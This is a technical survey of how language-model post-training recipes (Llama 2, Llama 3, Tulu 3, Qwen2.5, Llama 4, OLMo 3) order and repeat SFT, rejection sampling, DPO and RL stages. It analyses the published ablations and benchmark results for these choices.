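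| Choice of examples | Llama3-8B | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

Held-out losses are not comparable between models trained on different datasets, because each dataset has its own kind of text. Kang and colleagues suggest first discarding models with both a low score and a high held-out loss, then ranking the rest by Pass@64. To predict the final score as well, a team can run RL from a few candidates and fit a line to the results.

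Each correlation is based on 10 to 17 models, all tested on mathematics, and the table omits Qwen3 because its final scores were too close to rank usefully. The method also requires at least 64 samples per problem, which takes a lot of compute when solutions are long. It still takes far less compute than several RL runs, and is more reliable than choosing the checkpoint with the best score after SFT.

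## Whether to repeat the cycle of stages

The InstructGPT team noted that its reward-model and PPO steps could be repeated with fresh comparisons, but did only a little of this. A year later, Meta made repetition central to its recipe for Llama 2-Chat, the assistant version of its open-weight model Llama 2.

Meta repeated the cycle mainly because each improvement in the chat model moves its outputs away from the responses the reward model learned from. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) write in *LLAMA 2* that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly if it is not trained on the new outputs. Meta therefore collected new comparisons from its latest chat models before each new round of tuning. These comparisons extend the reward model's data to cover the chat model's new outputs, while a KL penalty keeps the chat model close to the data the reward model already has.

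### Llama 2's five versions

Meta began with SFT and stopped after collecting 27,540 demonstrations. When the team checked 180 examples by hand, the SFT model's answers were often as good as the annotators', so it moved most of the annotation effort to comparisons. An annotator wrote a prompt, chose the better of two responses from different variants of the model, and rated on a four-step scale how much better it was. The comparisons arrived in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 in the first to 249,356 in the last and totaled about 1.4 million.

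As the batches came in, Meta trained better versions of its two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and five successive chat models, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) usually refers to RL against a reward model trained on human comparisons, but Meta also used the term for rejection sampling.

Through V4, rejection sampling was the only method. The most recent chat model generated the answers, and the best available reward model selected among them. Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated answers, and the smaller models trained on its selected ones. After V4, Meta added PPO, starting from the rejection-sampling checkpoint. PPO ran for 200 to 400 iterations. On the largest model, each iteration took about 330 seconds, so a run took roughly 18 to 37 hours.

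Touvron and colleagues note that repeating the cycle makes the two methods more alike, because training a new version of the model every few weeks keeps the answers used in rejection sampling from getting very old.

The paper's clearest statement about starting weights is in a paragraph on sampling temperature, which describes training as "always starting from the base model on each new RLHF version". Read literally, this means that every version restarted from the pretrained model. But the paper uses such terms loosely. It also calls the policy that PPO optimizes "the pretrained language model", although PPO started from a fine-tuned checkpoint, so "base model" may mean the first SFT model. On either reading, the chat model's weights did not pass from one version to the next.

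### Forgetting between versions

Up to V3, each version's rejection-sampling data came only from the version before it. The models kept improving overall, but some abilities declined. The team noticed from reading outputs that V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. From V4 onwards, the team added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data.

Touvron and colleagues report that including older answers improved performance considerably and addressed the decline, but they give no figures for either the decline or the improvement. V4 also had more comparisons and newer reward models than V3, so the older answers may not explain all of the improvement.

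The paper does not identify the cause, but the data could have caused the loss. If V2 rhymed a little less well than V1, or the reward model gave rhyme little weight, then V3 would have learned weaker rhyming from the selected poems, and its data contained no older poems to correct this. Adding answers from V1 would help in that case. Overwritten weights, the usual explanation for forgetting, fit poorly if every version restarted from the same model. If the weights did carry over, adding V1's answers would still help, because old examples protect old abilities, much as the pretraining data did in PPO-ptx.

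Meta also had a routine check for such losses. In the next round of annotation, both the new model and the previous one wrote responses, so annotators compared the two on new prompts without extra annotation work.

### Win rates across the versions

Meta tracked progress by comparing each SFT and RLHF version with ChatGPT on 1,586 safety prompts and 584 helpfulness prompts. With Meta's own reward models as judges, Llama 2-Chat passed a 50% win rate on both sets after V3. This comparison was biased towards Llama 2-Chat because reward models of the same kind had selected its training answers. Meta therefore repeated it with GPT-4 as the judge, randomly swapping the order of the answers. Llama 2-Chat's advantage was smaller in this second comparison, but the latest version still won more than 60% of the time.

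Human raters favored Llama 2-Chat over ChatGPT less often than GPT-4 did. On about 4,000 helpfulness prompts, they preferred the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat 36% of the time, preferred ChatGPT 32.5% of the time, and called the remaining 31.5% ties. Without the ties, Llama 2-Chat's win rate is about 53%. The two evaluations used different prompts, and the human set had none on coding or reasoning, so the gap does not measure GPT-4's bias. It does suggest that the height of the win-rate curve depends heavily on the judge.

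### Six rounds in Llama 3

Meta kept the cycle for Llama 3 a year later but changed its steps. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds, each with new human comparisons and new SFT data. In each round, Meta trained a reward model, used it for rejection sampling, fine-tuned on the selected answers and other data, and finished with DPO.

| | Llama 2-Chat | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | Five RLHF versions | Six |
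| Start of the chat model | "Base model" in each version | Pretrained checkpoint |
| Source of candidate answers | Latest 70B model; from V4, also the best answers of all earlier versions | Usually the best checkpoint from the previous round, or the best one for a particular skill |
| Comparisons for the reward model | All so far, plus public datasets | All so far, without near-ties |
| Training of the chat model | Rejection sampling, with PPO added after V4 | SFT, including rejection-sampled answers, then DPO |

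For each prompt, the chosen checkpoint typically generated between 10 and 30 answers. Since the reward model and the SFT stage both started from the pretrained checkpoint, improvements carried over between rounds mainly through the data, and so could flaws. Models had generated most of the data, and in the early rounds the team found too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies in it, which it used rules to remove or rebalance.

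The reward model trained on every usable comparison collected so far, while DPO mainly used the latest batches. The best models from the previous round wrote the responses in those batches, so those responses were closer to what the model in training would write.

After picking the better of two responses, annotators could also edit it or prompt the model to improve it, so some prompts had three ranked responses (edited, chosen and rejected, from best to worst). Unlike selection alone, an edit can add something that neither model had produced.

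Meta tried PPO again but preferred DPO, which does not sample during training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on instruction-following benchmarks such as IFEval, which tests whether responses obey checkable instructions. The paper gives no scores for this comparison, so the size of DPO's advantage is unknown.

Another reason was to make the work easier to organize. The paper presents the choice of SFT, rejection sampling and DPO as a way to manage complexity, because RL algorithms tend to be less stable and harder to scale. In a 2024 commentary on Llama 3.1, the newsletter Interconnects quotes a member of the post-training team who similarly said that the simple loop was easy to reproduce, and that groups working on areas such as code and mathematics "could async explore many different workstreams" and feed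 their data into it.

The team changed DPO in two ways. They excluded formatting tokens from the loss because these tokens appear in both the preferred and the rejected response, so the loss pushes their probability both up and down, which could make the model repeat itself or stop abruptly. They also added an SFT loss on the preferred response, with a weight of 0.2, to keep that response's probability from falling along with the rejected one's.

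### What repeated selection can gain

Suppose a model's answers to one prompt have normally distributed rewards with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected reward of the best of $K$ independent answers is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(r_1, \ldots, r_K)\right] = \mu + \sigma\, e_K$$

where $e_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For 10 answers $e_K$ is about 1.54, and for 30 it is about 2.04. At the lower end of Llama 3's range, the selected answer is therefore about 1.5 standard deviations better than the average one, and tripling the number of samples adds only another half.

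The gain is proportional to $\sigma$, so it shrinks as the answers grow alike. If the standard deviation halves, the gain from taking the best of 10 falls to 0.77 times the original standard deviation, and restoring the earlier gain would take more than 500 samples. If all ten answers to the question about pens give £8 with nearly the same working, choosing the best one gains very little.

Repeating the cycle by itself makes the answers more alike. If fine-tuning works perfectly, the new model's answers follow the same distribution as the old model's best of 10, and the standard deviation of their rewards is only about 0.59 times the old one. Choosing the best of 10 from the new model is then equivalent to choosing the best of 100 from the original. The table continues this for a third round, with rewards in standard deviations above the original mean.

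| Round | Equivalent choice from the original model | Mean reward after the round | Gain in the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best of 10 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| 2 | Best of 100 | 2.51 | 0.97 |
| 3 | Best of 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.73 |

Three rounds need 30 samples per prompt instead of 1,000. But with a fixed reward model, this idealized process only increases the probability of answers that the original model could already give, and each round adds less than the one before. Real fine-tuning copies the selected answers imperfectly and affects prompts outside the training set, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

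After RLHF, Llama 2's answers to a factual question became much the same even at high temperatures, while its answers to creative prompts stayed varied. Touvron and colleagues tested this by drawing 25 responses to each of 10 factual and 10 creative prompts at a range of temperatures. They found that the best temperature for sampling 10 to 100 answers from an RLHF model was between 1.2 and 1.3, and concluded that they had to readjust the temperature as they trained new versions.

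The reward model also becomes less useful when answers are similar. Llama 2's final helpfulness model matched annotators' preferences on 80.7% of helpfulness pairs where they rated one response significantly better, but on only 54.7% of pairs where they rated one negligibly better or were unsure. The share of these near-ties rose sharply over the 14 batches as the chat models improved. Choosing the best of 10 answers would raise quality by an average of 1.54 standard deviations if the reward model ranked them perfectly, but by only about 0.92 if its scores had a correlation of 0.6 with real quality (assuming both are normally distributed). Llama 3's team discarded near-ties from its training data, which removed noisy labels but meant that it had paid for comparisons it could not use.

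Llama 3 shows more directly the risk of repeating the cycle without new information. Its smaller models improved considerably when they trained on coding data from a larger model, but in initial experiments the 405-billion-parameter model did not benefit from its own data and sometimes got worse. The team then ran the model's programs through a parser, a linter (a tool that finds likely errors in code) and unit tests, and had the model revise the ones that failed. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first and correct after revision. The tests were also model-written, so they were imperfect, but running them provided the next round with information that the model's first answers did not contain.

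### Separating repetition from new data

The Llama 2 curve shows that later versions were better, but not how much of the improvement came from repetition. The first seven of the 14 batches contain only about 20% of the comparisons, and the last three contain 45%, so later versions drew on far more human data. Touvron and colleagues found that reward models became more accurate with more data and had not levelled off, so a single round at the end, with all the comparisons, might have achieved part of the same gain. The prompts also became harder, the annotators became more practised, and the method changed when PPO was added. Llama 3's six rounds are just as hard to interpret, and its paper does not compare them with a shorter schedule on the same data.

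Some good reasons to repeat the cycle are practical, and would hold even if one large round produced an equally good model. Interconnects counts five rounds of preference training for Llama 2, six for Llama 3.1 and four for Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, and considers the number mostly a practical matter. Annotation companies deliver comparisons in batches, and a small training run on each batch reveals problems before the whole budget is spent.

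Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied the rounds in a simulation. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the human labellers, and much smaller reward models were trained on its choices. A 410-million-parameter chat model was trained against the small reward models with PPO for four rounds, each of which added comparisons on 1,000 instructions. They looked for overoptimization, where the chat model's score from the small reward models rises without a matching improvement in the 7-billion-parameter model's judgement.

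Overoptimization tended to decrease over the rounds, but a little remained after the fourth under every design. For most designs, the gains in quality diminished after three rounds. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the newest ones or sampling from every round to keep the total constant. Part of the apparent gain from repetition therefore probably comes from the growing amount of data. The pooling result also supports Meta's decision to keep old comparisons for the reward model.

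The simulation also varied the starting weights. Restarting from the SFT model in each round was robust but limited how far the chat model could improve. Models that continued from the previous round, or from a blend of earlier weights, often failed to recover from early overoptimization. These results support the restarts in the Llama recipes, although the simulated chat model was more than 100 times smaller than the largest Llama 2 chat model.

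New labels arrived in every simulated round, so the study doesn't isolate repetition either. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) come closer to isolating it in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO, kept the sets of prompts and the source of reward fixed, and varied how often they updated the model that wrote the responses to match the one in training. For mathematics, a program checked the answers. For general instructions, a public reward model ranked the responses, and the best and worst formed a pair. AlpacaEval 2.0, in the last column, measures how often a judge, here GPT-4o, prefers the model's responses to a baseline's.

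| Model that wrote the responses | MATH-500 (%) | NuminaMath (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 47.4 | 33.9 | 21.3 |
| Starting model throughout | 53.7 | 36.4 | 38.3 |
| Updated every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | – |
| Updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 59.4 |
| Updated every 5 steps | – | – | 60.7 |
| Updated at every step | 58.7 | 39.6 | 60.1 |
| Updated at every step, with GRPO instead of DPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 55.0 |

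New responses added about 5 points on MATH-500 and more than 20 on AlpacaEval, without any new human data or a new reward model. Updating more often than every 100 steps made no clear difference in mathematics, where the standard errors on MATH-500 are more than a point. For instructions, the difference depended on the judge. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, GPT-4o gave the model updated every 10 steps a score of 43.0 and the one updated at every step 50.4, but an older GPT-4 judge gave them similar scores of 61.1 and 62.8.

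This is good evidence for using recent responses, but it does not show how many full rounds a recipe needs. Each run in the study carried its weights forward without a restart, a new SFT stage or further human comparisons. Updating every 10 steps over the 1,500 training steps on instructions gives about 150 updates, far more than the five or six rounds in the Llama recipes. The study also kept the reward model fixed, so it did not test the problem that led Meta to collect comparisons repeatedly.

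A test of human-data rounds also cannot keep the data entirely fixed, because the responses that people compare depend on which model wrote them. It can keep the number of prompts and labels fixed. *Humanline* (2025) describes a similar control for comparing offline DPO with DPO in rounds. The version in rounds discards about 18% of its pairs because the two scores are too close, so it starts with 22% more prompts to make the totals almost equal (1.22 × 0.82 ≈ 1.00). Both versions use the same reward model. The match is still imperfect because the version in rounds uses a wider variety of prompts.

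The equivalent test for human comparisons would compare spending the annotation budget all at once on outputs from the first SFT model with spending the same budget in five parts on outputs from successive models. None of these studies has run this test, so experiments have not established either five or six as the right number of rounds.

### Later recipes

Repeated rounds of human comparisons are much less prominent in recipes published since 2025. Nathan Lambert and Finbarr Timbers, who worked on open post-training recipes at the research institute Ai2, reviewed these recipes in Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* (2026). Lambert guesses that companies still use some human preference data but that synthetic data plays a much larger part. He also says that reward models are no longer the main target of RL. Companies do not publish everything, so they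 may use more human data than their reports suggest.

The shift to checkable rewards removes much of the original reason for repeating rounds, because a checking program doesn't need new comparisons as the model changes. PPO and GRPO also generate new responses within a single stage, while rejection sampling requires another round to do so. In 2024, Interconnects predicted that online training would replace the manual rounds once teams could automate the process.

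Ai2's recipes, Tulu 3 and OLMo 3, run SFT, DPO and RLVR once each. In the Interconnects review, Lambert attributes this simplicity largely to Ai2's size. Ai2 wanted to beat Llama 3's post-training but could not coordinate as many people.

Repetition continues in other forms. While building R1, DeepSeek repeatedly sampled from RL-trained models to make SFT data for later ones, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra goes through two rounds of distillation from specialist models. Training on human preferences also continues. Timbers points out that Nemotron 3 Super includes a conventional RLHF stage and gained a great deal from it. He suspects that some of the move away from preference training is due more to fashion than to rigorous ablations (experiments that remove one component at a time).

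## Whether preference optimization precedes reinforcement learning

Developers who run each stage only once have to decide whether to run preference optimization before or after RL. Ai2 ran DPO before RL in Tulu 3, released in November 2024, while Meta ran it after RL in Llama 4, released five months later. Most of the leading open recipes published since then have no separate DPO stage.

Running DPO before RL takes little compute and gives RL more correct answers to reward, but it may leave the model with fewer kinds of answer to explore. DPO can also run after RL to correct faults of tone or layout that a checking program doesn't measure, though this may undo part of what the model learned during RL.

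### Three stages in Tulu 3

Ai2 built Tulu 3 on Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, first at 8 and 70 billion parameters and later at 405 billion. In *Tulu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) give each stage its own purpose and data.

SFT covers a broad range of skills, with about 939,000 prompts on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, programming, instruction following, conversation and safety. The team first looked for the best data for each skill separately, then combined the datasets and adjusted the mixture to improve the skills that lagged.

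The team used DPO to improve results across all its evaluations. For a typical prompt, four models wrote responses, and GPT-4o rated each one for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The response with the highest average rating became the preferred one, and one chosen at random from the lower-rated responses became the rejected one. The team trained the 8B model on about 271,000 pairs and the 70B model on about 334,000.

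RLVR had the narrowest purpose, to improve particular skills with checkable answers. Its 29,946 prompts consisted of 7,473 school-level word problems from GSM8K, 7,500 competition problems from MATH, and 14,973 instructions with a constraint that a program can verify, such as a required number of paragraphs. Training used PPO, with a reward of 10 points for a correct response and 0 for any other.

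This last stage also drew on preference data. The team initialized PPO's value model from a reward model trained on preference pairs, because in an earlier test this worked better than starting from the DPO model. Adding the reward model's score to the reward for correct answers gave worse results on GSM8K and noisier averages, so the final runs rewarded only correctness.

### RLVR from an SFT or a DPO checkpoint

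Lambert and colleagues compared two starting points for RLVR on GSM8K. They ran it from a mid-project DPO checkpoint and from the weaker SFT checkpoint that the DPO model was trained from, with four strengths of KL penalty for each. The runs lasted about 100,000 episodes, or roughly 13 passes through the training problems.

Runs starting from the SFT and DPO models reached the same reward on the training problems. With the same penalty weight, the run from SFT had a larger KL divergence from its starting model, which the team attributes to the SFT model being further from good performance on GSM8K. Runs from the stronger DPO model usually did better on the test problems, but the paper gives no table of scores for this comparison. In its *Tulu 3* announcement, Ai2 adds that RLVR produced bigger gains when it started from SFT, but that the best final models had gone through DPO first.

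RLVR can improve the SFT model more than the DPO model and still leave it with a lower final score, because the SFT model starts lower. In the released 8B models, the SFT checkpoint scores 76.2% on GSM8K and the DPO checkpoint scores 84.3%. RLVR would have to add 8.1 points to the SFT model's score to match the DPO model's score before RLVR.

KL is measured from each run's own starting checkpoint, so the figure for the run that started from the DPO checkpoint leaves out how far the model had already moved during DPO. The lower figure shows that RLVR had less left to change after DPO, but the finished model may not have been closer to the original SFT model.

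The comparison also gave one branch an extra stage. The DPO checkpoint had learned from many preference pairs that the SFT checkpoint never saw, so its better test results support including a DPO stage somewhere in the recipe. Testing the position of that stage would have required a third branch with RLVR first and DPO second, using the same data, and the paper reports no such run. The start-point test also covers only one fairly easy benchmark, on which even the SFT model was often right.

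### What the gains from RLVR can show

The next table gives scores for the three sizes of Tulu 3 after SFT, DPO and RLVR, in that order. The AlpacaEval 2 scores compare each model's responses with GPT-4 Turbo's and adjust for length.

| Benchmark | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76.2 → 84.3 → 87.6 | 91.1 → 93.5 → 93.5 | 93.6 → 94.2 → 95.5 |
| MATH | 31.5 → 42.0 → 43.7 | 53.7 → 62.3 → 63.0 | 63.4 → 59.9 → 67.3 |
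| IFEval | 72.8 → 81.1 → 82.4 | 82.1 → 82.6 → 83.2 | 82.4 → 85.0 → 86.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 → 33.5 → 34.5 | 26.3 → 49.6 → 49.8 | 30.4 → 49.8 → 51.4 |

On the 8B model, DPO contributed much more than RLVR, even in mathematics. The order of the stages may explain some of this difference, because the first stage makes the easier improvements.

Across 12 evaluations, RLVR raised the 8B model's average score from 64.4 to 64.8. (Other tables in the paper give 64.7 and 65.1 because they use higher scores for one reasoning benchmark.) The individual scores suggest that RLVR improved a few skills while most stayed the same. GSM8K, MATH and IFEval, which match the RLVR training data, gained a combined 6.3 points. The other nine evaluations lost a combined 1.6 points, mainly on safety and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

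Chance is unlikely to explain the whole 3.3-point gain on GSM8K, which is about 43 more correct answers out of 1,319. Treating the two results as independent samples gives a standard error of about 1.3 points for the difference. The 0.4-point gain in the average is harder to judge. It is slightly larger than the 0.3-point spread the team found when it repeated SFT on the 8B model with five random seeds (averages of 59.8 to 60.1), but the team did not publish repeated RLVR runs. It also chose the final 8B checkpoint by its MATH and IFEval scores, which makes the gains on those two tests look somewhat larger than they would on new problems.

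At 70B, the average rose from 75.9 to 76.0 after RLVR. The unrounded difference is only about 0.04 points, while three SFT runs with different seeds had averages between 70.0 and 72.6, so this is no evidence of an overall improvement. It isn't good evidence against RLVR either, because RLVR barely changed the model and GSM8K scores were already close to their ceiling. The model's KL divergence from the DPO checkpoint stayed well below 1 throughout, which Lambert and colleagues attribute to the low learning rate.

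The best evidence for the last stage, RLVR, comes from the 405B model. The team dropped the GSM8K prompts because the model already did so well on them, and the instruction prompts because they had not helped much in early runs. Training on the MATH prompts alone raised the MATH score by more than 5 points after 25 steps and by 7.4 points after 75. The team stopped there for lack of compute, before the score had levelled off.

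DPO had lowered the same model's MATH score by 3.5 points, although it had raised the scores of the two smaller models. Running RLVR last let the team recover the lost points. Running DPO after RLVR might have removed part of RLVR's gain, but DPO might also have behaved differently on a model that RL had already changed.

### Results on unseen tests

The team also kept a second set of evaluations that it did not look at during development. On these, the 8B model's average rose from 29.9 after SFT to 31.9 after DPO and 32.4 after RLVR. The 70B model's average rose from 41.0 after SFT to 44.4 after DPO and was unchanged after RLVR. The order of the stages therefore worked beyond the development benchmarks.

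The mathematics results are more complicated. DPO raised the 8B model's MATH score by 10.5 points but added only 0.7 on DeepMind Mathematics, one of the unseen tests. RLVR then added 1.7 points on MATH and 2.4 on DeepMind Mathematics. Lambert and colleagues explain that their models had learned to write mathematics in LaTeX, a typesetting language, which suits MATH but interfered with the reasoning and with the program that extracted the answers on DeepMind Mathematics. A good part of DPO's gain on MATH may therefore come from adaptation to the format.

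By contrast, the 8B model's score on the hard subset of BigCodeBench fell from 11.5% after SFT to 9.5% after DPO and 7.4% after RLVR. The 70B model's score rose from 12.2% after SFT to 23.0% after DPO, then slipped to 21.6% after RLVR. The paper's general statement that the later stages improve performance on harder unseen programming tasks is therefore true only of the 70B model. The test has 148 problems, so the 8B model's total decline amounts to about six problems.

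### Preference stages that failed

A DPO stage does not always improve a model. Lambert and colleagues tried several preference methods on an early SFT checkpoint with an average score of 55.7. Standard DPO lowered the score to 55.2, and PPO against a reward model lowered it to 54.5 and 55.5 with two settings. SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, lowered it to 51.8 and 52.9.

Only length-normalized DPO raised the average, to 57.3. It divides the change in each response's log-probability by the response's length:

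$$L = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\left(\frac{\Delta_w}{|y_w|} - \frac{\Delta_l}{|y_l|}\right)\right)\right]$$

Here $|y_w|$ and $|y_l|$ are the numbers of tokens in the preferred and rejected responses, and the other symbols are defined as in the DPO loss. Suppose the preferred response has 200 tokens and the rejected one 50, and an update raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.05. Under ordinary DPO, the total log-probability rises by 10 for the preferred response and 2.5 for the rejected one, so the margin grows by 7.5 even though the model has learned nothing about which response is better. Dividing by length makes both gains 0.05, so the margin does not change.

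Settings mattered as much as the choice of loss. Length-normalized DPO scored 57.3 after one pass through the data but 53.4 after three passes with the other settings unchanged. Lowering $\beta$ as well reduced the score to 46.8. A team that tried only one of these configurations could have concluded that the DPO stage was valuable or that it was harmful, depending on which one it chose.

Later in the project, Lambert and colleagues compared PPO and DPO again on the same prompts. PPO came close to DPO's average but took far more compute, so they kept DPO for preference optimization and used PPO only for RLVR. They add that they had not tuned the reward model and that PPO might do better with more effort.

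Ai2 also tried online DPO, in which the current model writes two responses and a reward model ranks them. Training started from a DPO checkpoint and ran for 200,000 episodes on mathematics problems. GSM8K improved little or not at all, and MATH got worse. Lanchantin and colleagues later had better results in mathematics using DPO with updated responses, possibly because they used a checking program. Ai2 relied on a reward model, which can score a well-presented wrong solution above a correct one.

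The last failed attempt was a repeated cycle with rejection sampling. The model trained with SFT and DPO wrote several new responses to each SFT prompt, a judge picked the best, and Ai2 ran all the stages again on the result. The gains were too small for the compute used. Publicly available models often struggled to pick the best response, and results were much better when the original response stayed among the candidates. Ai2 therefore found little benefit in the kind of cycle Meta used for Llama 3, where each round ended with DPO. Meta, however, had new human comparisons in every round.

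### The division of labour in Qwen2 and Qwen2.5

Alibaba's Qwen2, released in mid-2024, also put preference optimization after SFT, but used the DPO loss in two stages. In the first, offline stage, the model was trained on preference pairs the team had already collected. In the second, online stage, the current model generated several responses, a reward model selected the best and the worst, and the model was trained on that pair with DPO. The second stage resembles the online DPO that Ai2 tried and abandoned.

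Qwen2.5, from later that year, kept the offline DPO stage and replaced the online one with GRPO. Like Tulu 3, it runs SFT, then DPO, then RL, but the two teams used the last two stages for almost opposite purposes.

Alibaba ran offline DPO before online GRPO. The DPO stage covered mathematics, programming, logical reasoning and instruction following. The SFT model answered new questions in these areas, and answers that passed a quality check became preferred responses while those that failed became rejected ones. This produced about 150,000 pairs. The GRPO stage used a reward model to improve qualities such as truthfulness, helpfulness, conciseness and harmlessness.

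Alibaba's stated reason was that reward models judge reasoning poorly, although the correct answers are often known. Alibaba checked answers in advance with human review and automatic tests, which produced reliable preference pairs without a reward model. Reward models are more useful for judging smaller differences in quality between acceptable answers, and Alibaba left those to the online stage.

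Ai2 used a model's ratings for DPO and a checking program for RL. It also built preference pairs for mathematics and programming, but neither set improved scores on its target benchmarks, and both slightly lowered the average. Only the pairs for precise instruction following went into the final mixture. Ai2's pairs came from a different source than Qwen2.5's, so the two teams' results don't establish whether DPO on checked answers is a good way to teach mathematics.

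A list of stages tends to merge two separate choices. A recipe has to settle whether training on a fixed set of preference pairs or on the model's new samples comes first, and which skills to train on the new samples. Tulu 3 used new samples for problems with checkable answers, and later reasoning models did the same on a much larger scale. Alibaba published no experiment that swapped the skills between the two stages.

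### DPO after RL in Llama 4

In its April 2025 announcement of Llama 4, Meta described a light SFT stage, then online RL, then a light DPO stage. Meta said that SFT and DPO could constrain the model too much and limit its exploration during RL, which lowered accuracy in reasoning, programming and mathematics. It therefore used earlier Llama models to identify easy examples and removed them, cutting more than half of its SFT data, and 95% for its largest model, Behemoth. It used DPO at the end to address remaining problems with response quality.

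The concern about exploration arises because RL learns only from responses the model samples. Suppose an earlier stage raises the probability of one way of solving a problem from 90% to 99%. With 16 samples, the chance that all of them use that method rises from about 19% to about 85%. If a less common method would have worked better, GRPO will then usually have no example of it to reward. SFT can cause this by repeating the same solutions many times, and DPO by lowering the probability of everything that resembles the rejected responses.

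Meta published no ablation comparing DPO before RL with DPO after it, or separating the effect of lighter SFT from that of moving DPO. Meta also selected harder prompts for RL and kept filtering out those that had become easy, which could account for some of the improvement.

In Tulu 3's start-point ablation, the DPO checkpoint was usually the better start, which seems to contradict Meta's claim. The difficulty of the problems may explain the difference. A model that already solves three-quarters of the GSM8K problems needs little exploration to reach a high reward, so a narrower range of answers does it little harm. On problems it rarely solves, the same narrowing could stop it from finding a solution. Meta's claim concerned its hardest domains, where Ai2 did not run the comparison.

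If exploration is the main worry, doing less DPO before RL may be enough, without moving it to the end. A separate reason to put DPO last is that rewarding only correct answers can leave responses untidy or unhelpful, as DeepSeek found when R1-Zero mixed languages, and a final preference stage can clean these up. But that stage must be light, because a DPO loss does not directly reward correct answers unless the preference pairs were chosen by correctness.

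### OLMo 3 and pairs from strong and weak models

OLMo 3 is a family of fully open models that Ai2 released in late 2025. The Think version, which reasons before it answers, and the Instruct version, which answers directly, both went through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, the same order as Tulu 3. Interconnects describes the recipe as a version of Tulu 3's for reasoning. For a third branch, RL-Zero, Ai2 applied RL to the base model.

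The preference pairs for the Think version came from a method called delta learning. Ai2 had Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B answer each prompt and treated the larger model's response as the preferred one, so no judge had to compare the two. The method assumes that the difference between a stronger and a weaker response is informative even if the stronger one is no better than what the model in training could already write.

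SFT trains a model to copy the large model's whole response, including its faults, and cannot use the difference between that response and a weaker model's. A model that has already learned most of what it can from the large one therefore gains little from more copying. In DPO, features that both responses share largely cancel out, leaving those that distinguish a capable model from a weak one. Finbarr Timbers compares this in Interconnects to an image-generation technique in which the difference between a model late in training and the same model early in training can guide the output.

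Neither response in such a pair comes from the model being trained. This is slightly at odds with Tulu 3, where including responses from the SFT model improved the average. A consistent difference in quality may matter more than the source of the responses, but the two recipes differ in too many ways to confirm this.

Ai2 repeated the comparison for OLMo 3 and again found that RL gave better overall results when it started from the DPO checkpoint than from the SFT checkpoint. This extends the earlier short-answer result to a reasoning model. It has the same limitation, because the DPO branch had again received an extra stage of training.

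The table compares the five recipes.

| Recipe | Order | Basis of the fixed preference pairs | Main signal in the online stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | SFT, offline DPO, online DPO | Preferences collected beforehand | Reward model |
| Qwen2.5 | SFT, DPO, GRPO | Answers that passed or failed checks | Reward model |
| Tulu 3 | SFT, DPO, RLVR | Mostly GPT-4o's ratings | Checking program |
| Llama 4 | Light SFT, online RL, light DPO | Response quality, without published details | Not published in detail |
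| OLMo 3 Think | SFT, DPO, RLVR | A stronger and a weaker model | Mainly checking programs |

### Whether a small comparison carries over

Most published tests use one model size and a few benchmarks, so their value depends on how well their results transfer. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen2.5's instruction-tuned models with various post-training methods, using the same software. Li ran each method alone from the same starting model, so the study compares the methods but not their order. The table shows GSM8K scores. Li did not run SGRPO, the study's name for one version of GRPO, at the larger size.

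| Training | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 54.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 58.0 | – |

SimPO was the worst of these methods at 1.5B and the best at 7B. SFT beat DPO at 1.5B but added almost nothing at 7B. In this comparison, Li used LoRA, which trains a small number of additional weights, only for the 7B model. LoRA and full training differed little in a check at 3B, so model size is the more likely cause of the reversal.

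Answer format again explains part of the result. At 7B, strict scoring rejected correctly solved but misformatted answers that would have added 3.9 points to the SFT model's score, while SimPO's answers were unusually well formatted. At 1.5B, the scores of five methods spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.54 on MATH. A test of stage order on GSM8K alone could therefore measure which order best trains a model to use the expected format.

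Li also compared 20 versions of DPO at 1.5B. None was significantly better than the original after a correction for the number of comparisons, and SimPO was significantly worse. With only five runs of each version, the study could reliably detect only large differences. It does not prove that the others are all equivalent, and the best variant averaged 4.1 points more than ordinary DPO. All the models had already been through Alibaba's post-training, including DPO and GRPO, so the results may differ for a base model or one with SFT alone.

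These findings weaken any general rule drawn from the Tulu 3 ablation, though they don't suggest that the opposite order would be better. They suggest that a team should repeat the comparison near the model size and on the tasks it cares about.

### Why most recipes dropped the separate DPO stage

DeepSeek-V3, released about a month after Tulu 3, went from SFT to GRPO without a DPO stage. Timbers writes in Interconnects that almost every leading recipe except OLMo 3 stopped using DPO after DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. The 2026 recipes that the review covers support his account. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 goes from SFT to RL, and Z.ai's GLM-5 follows SFT with several RL stages. For MiMo-V2-Flash, Xiaomi trains specialist models and then distils them into one. The review lists no separate DPO stage for any of the three.

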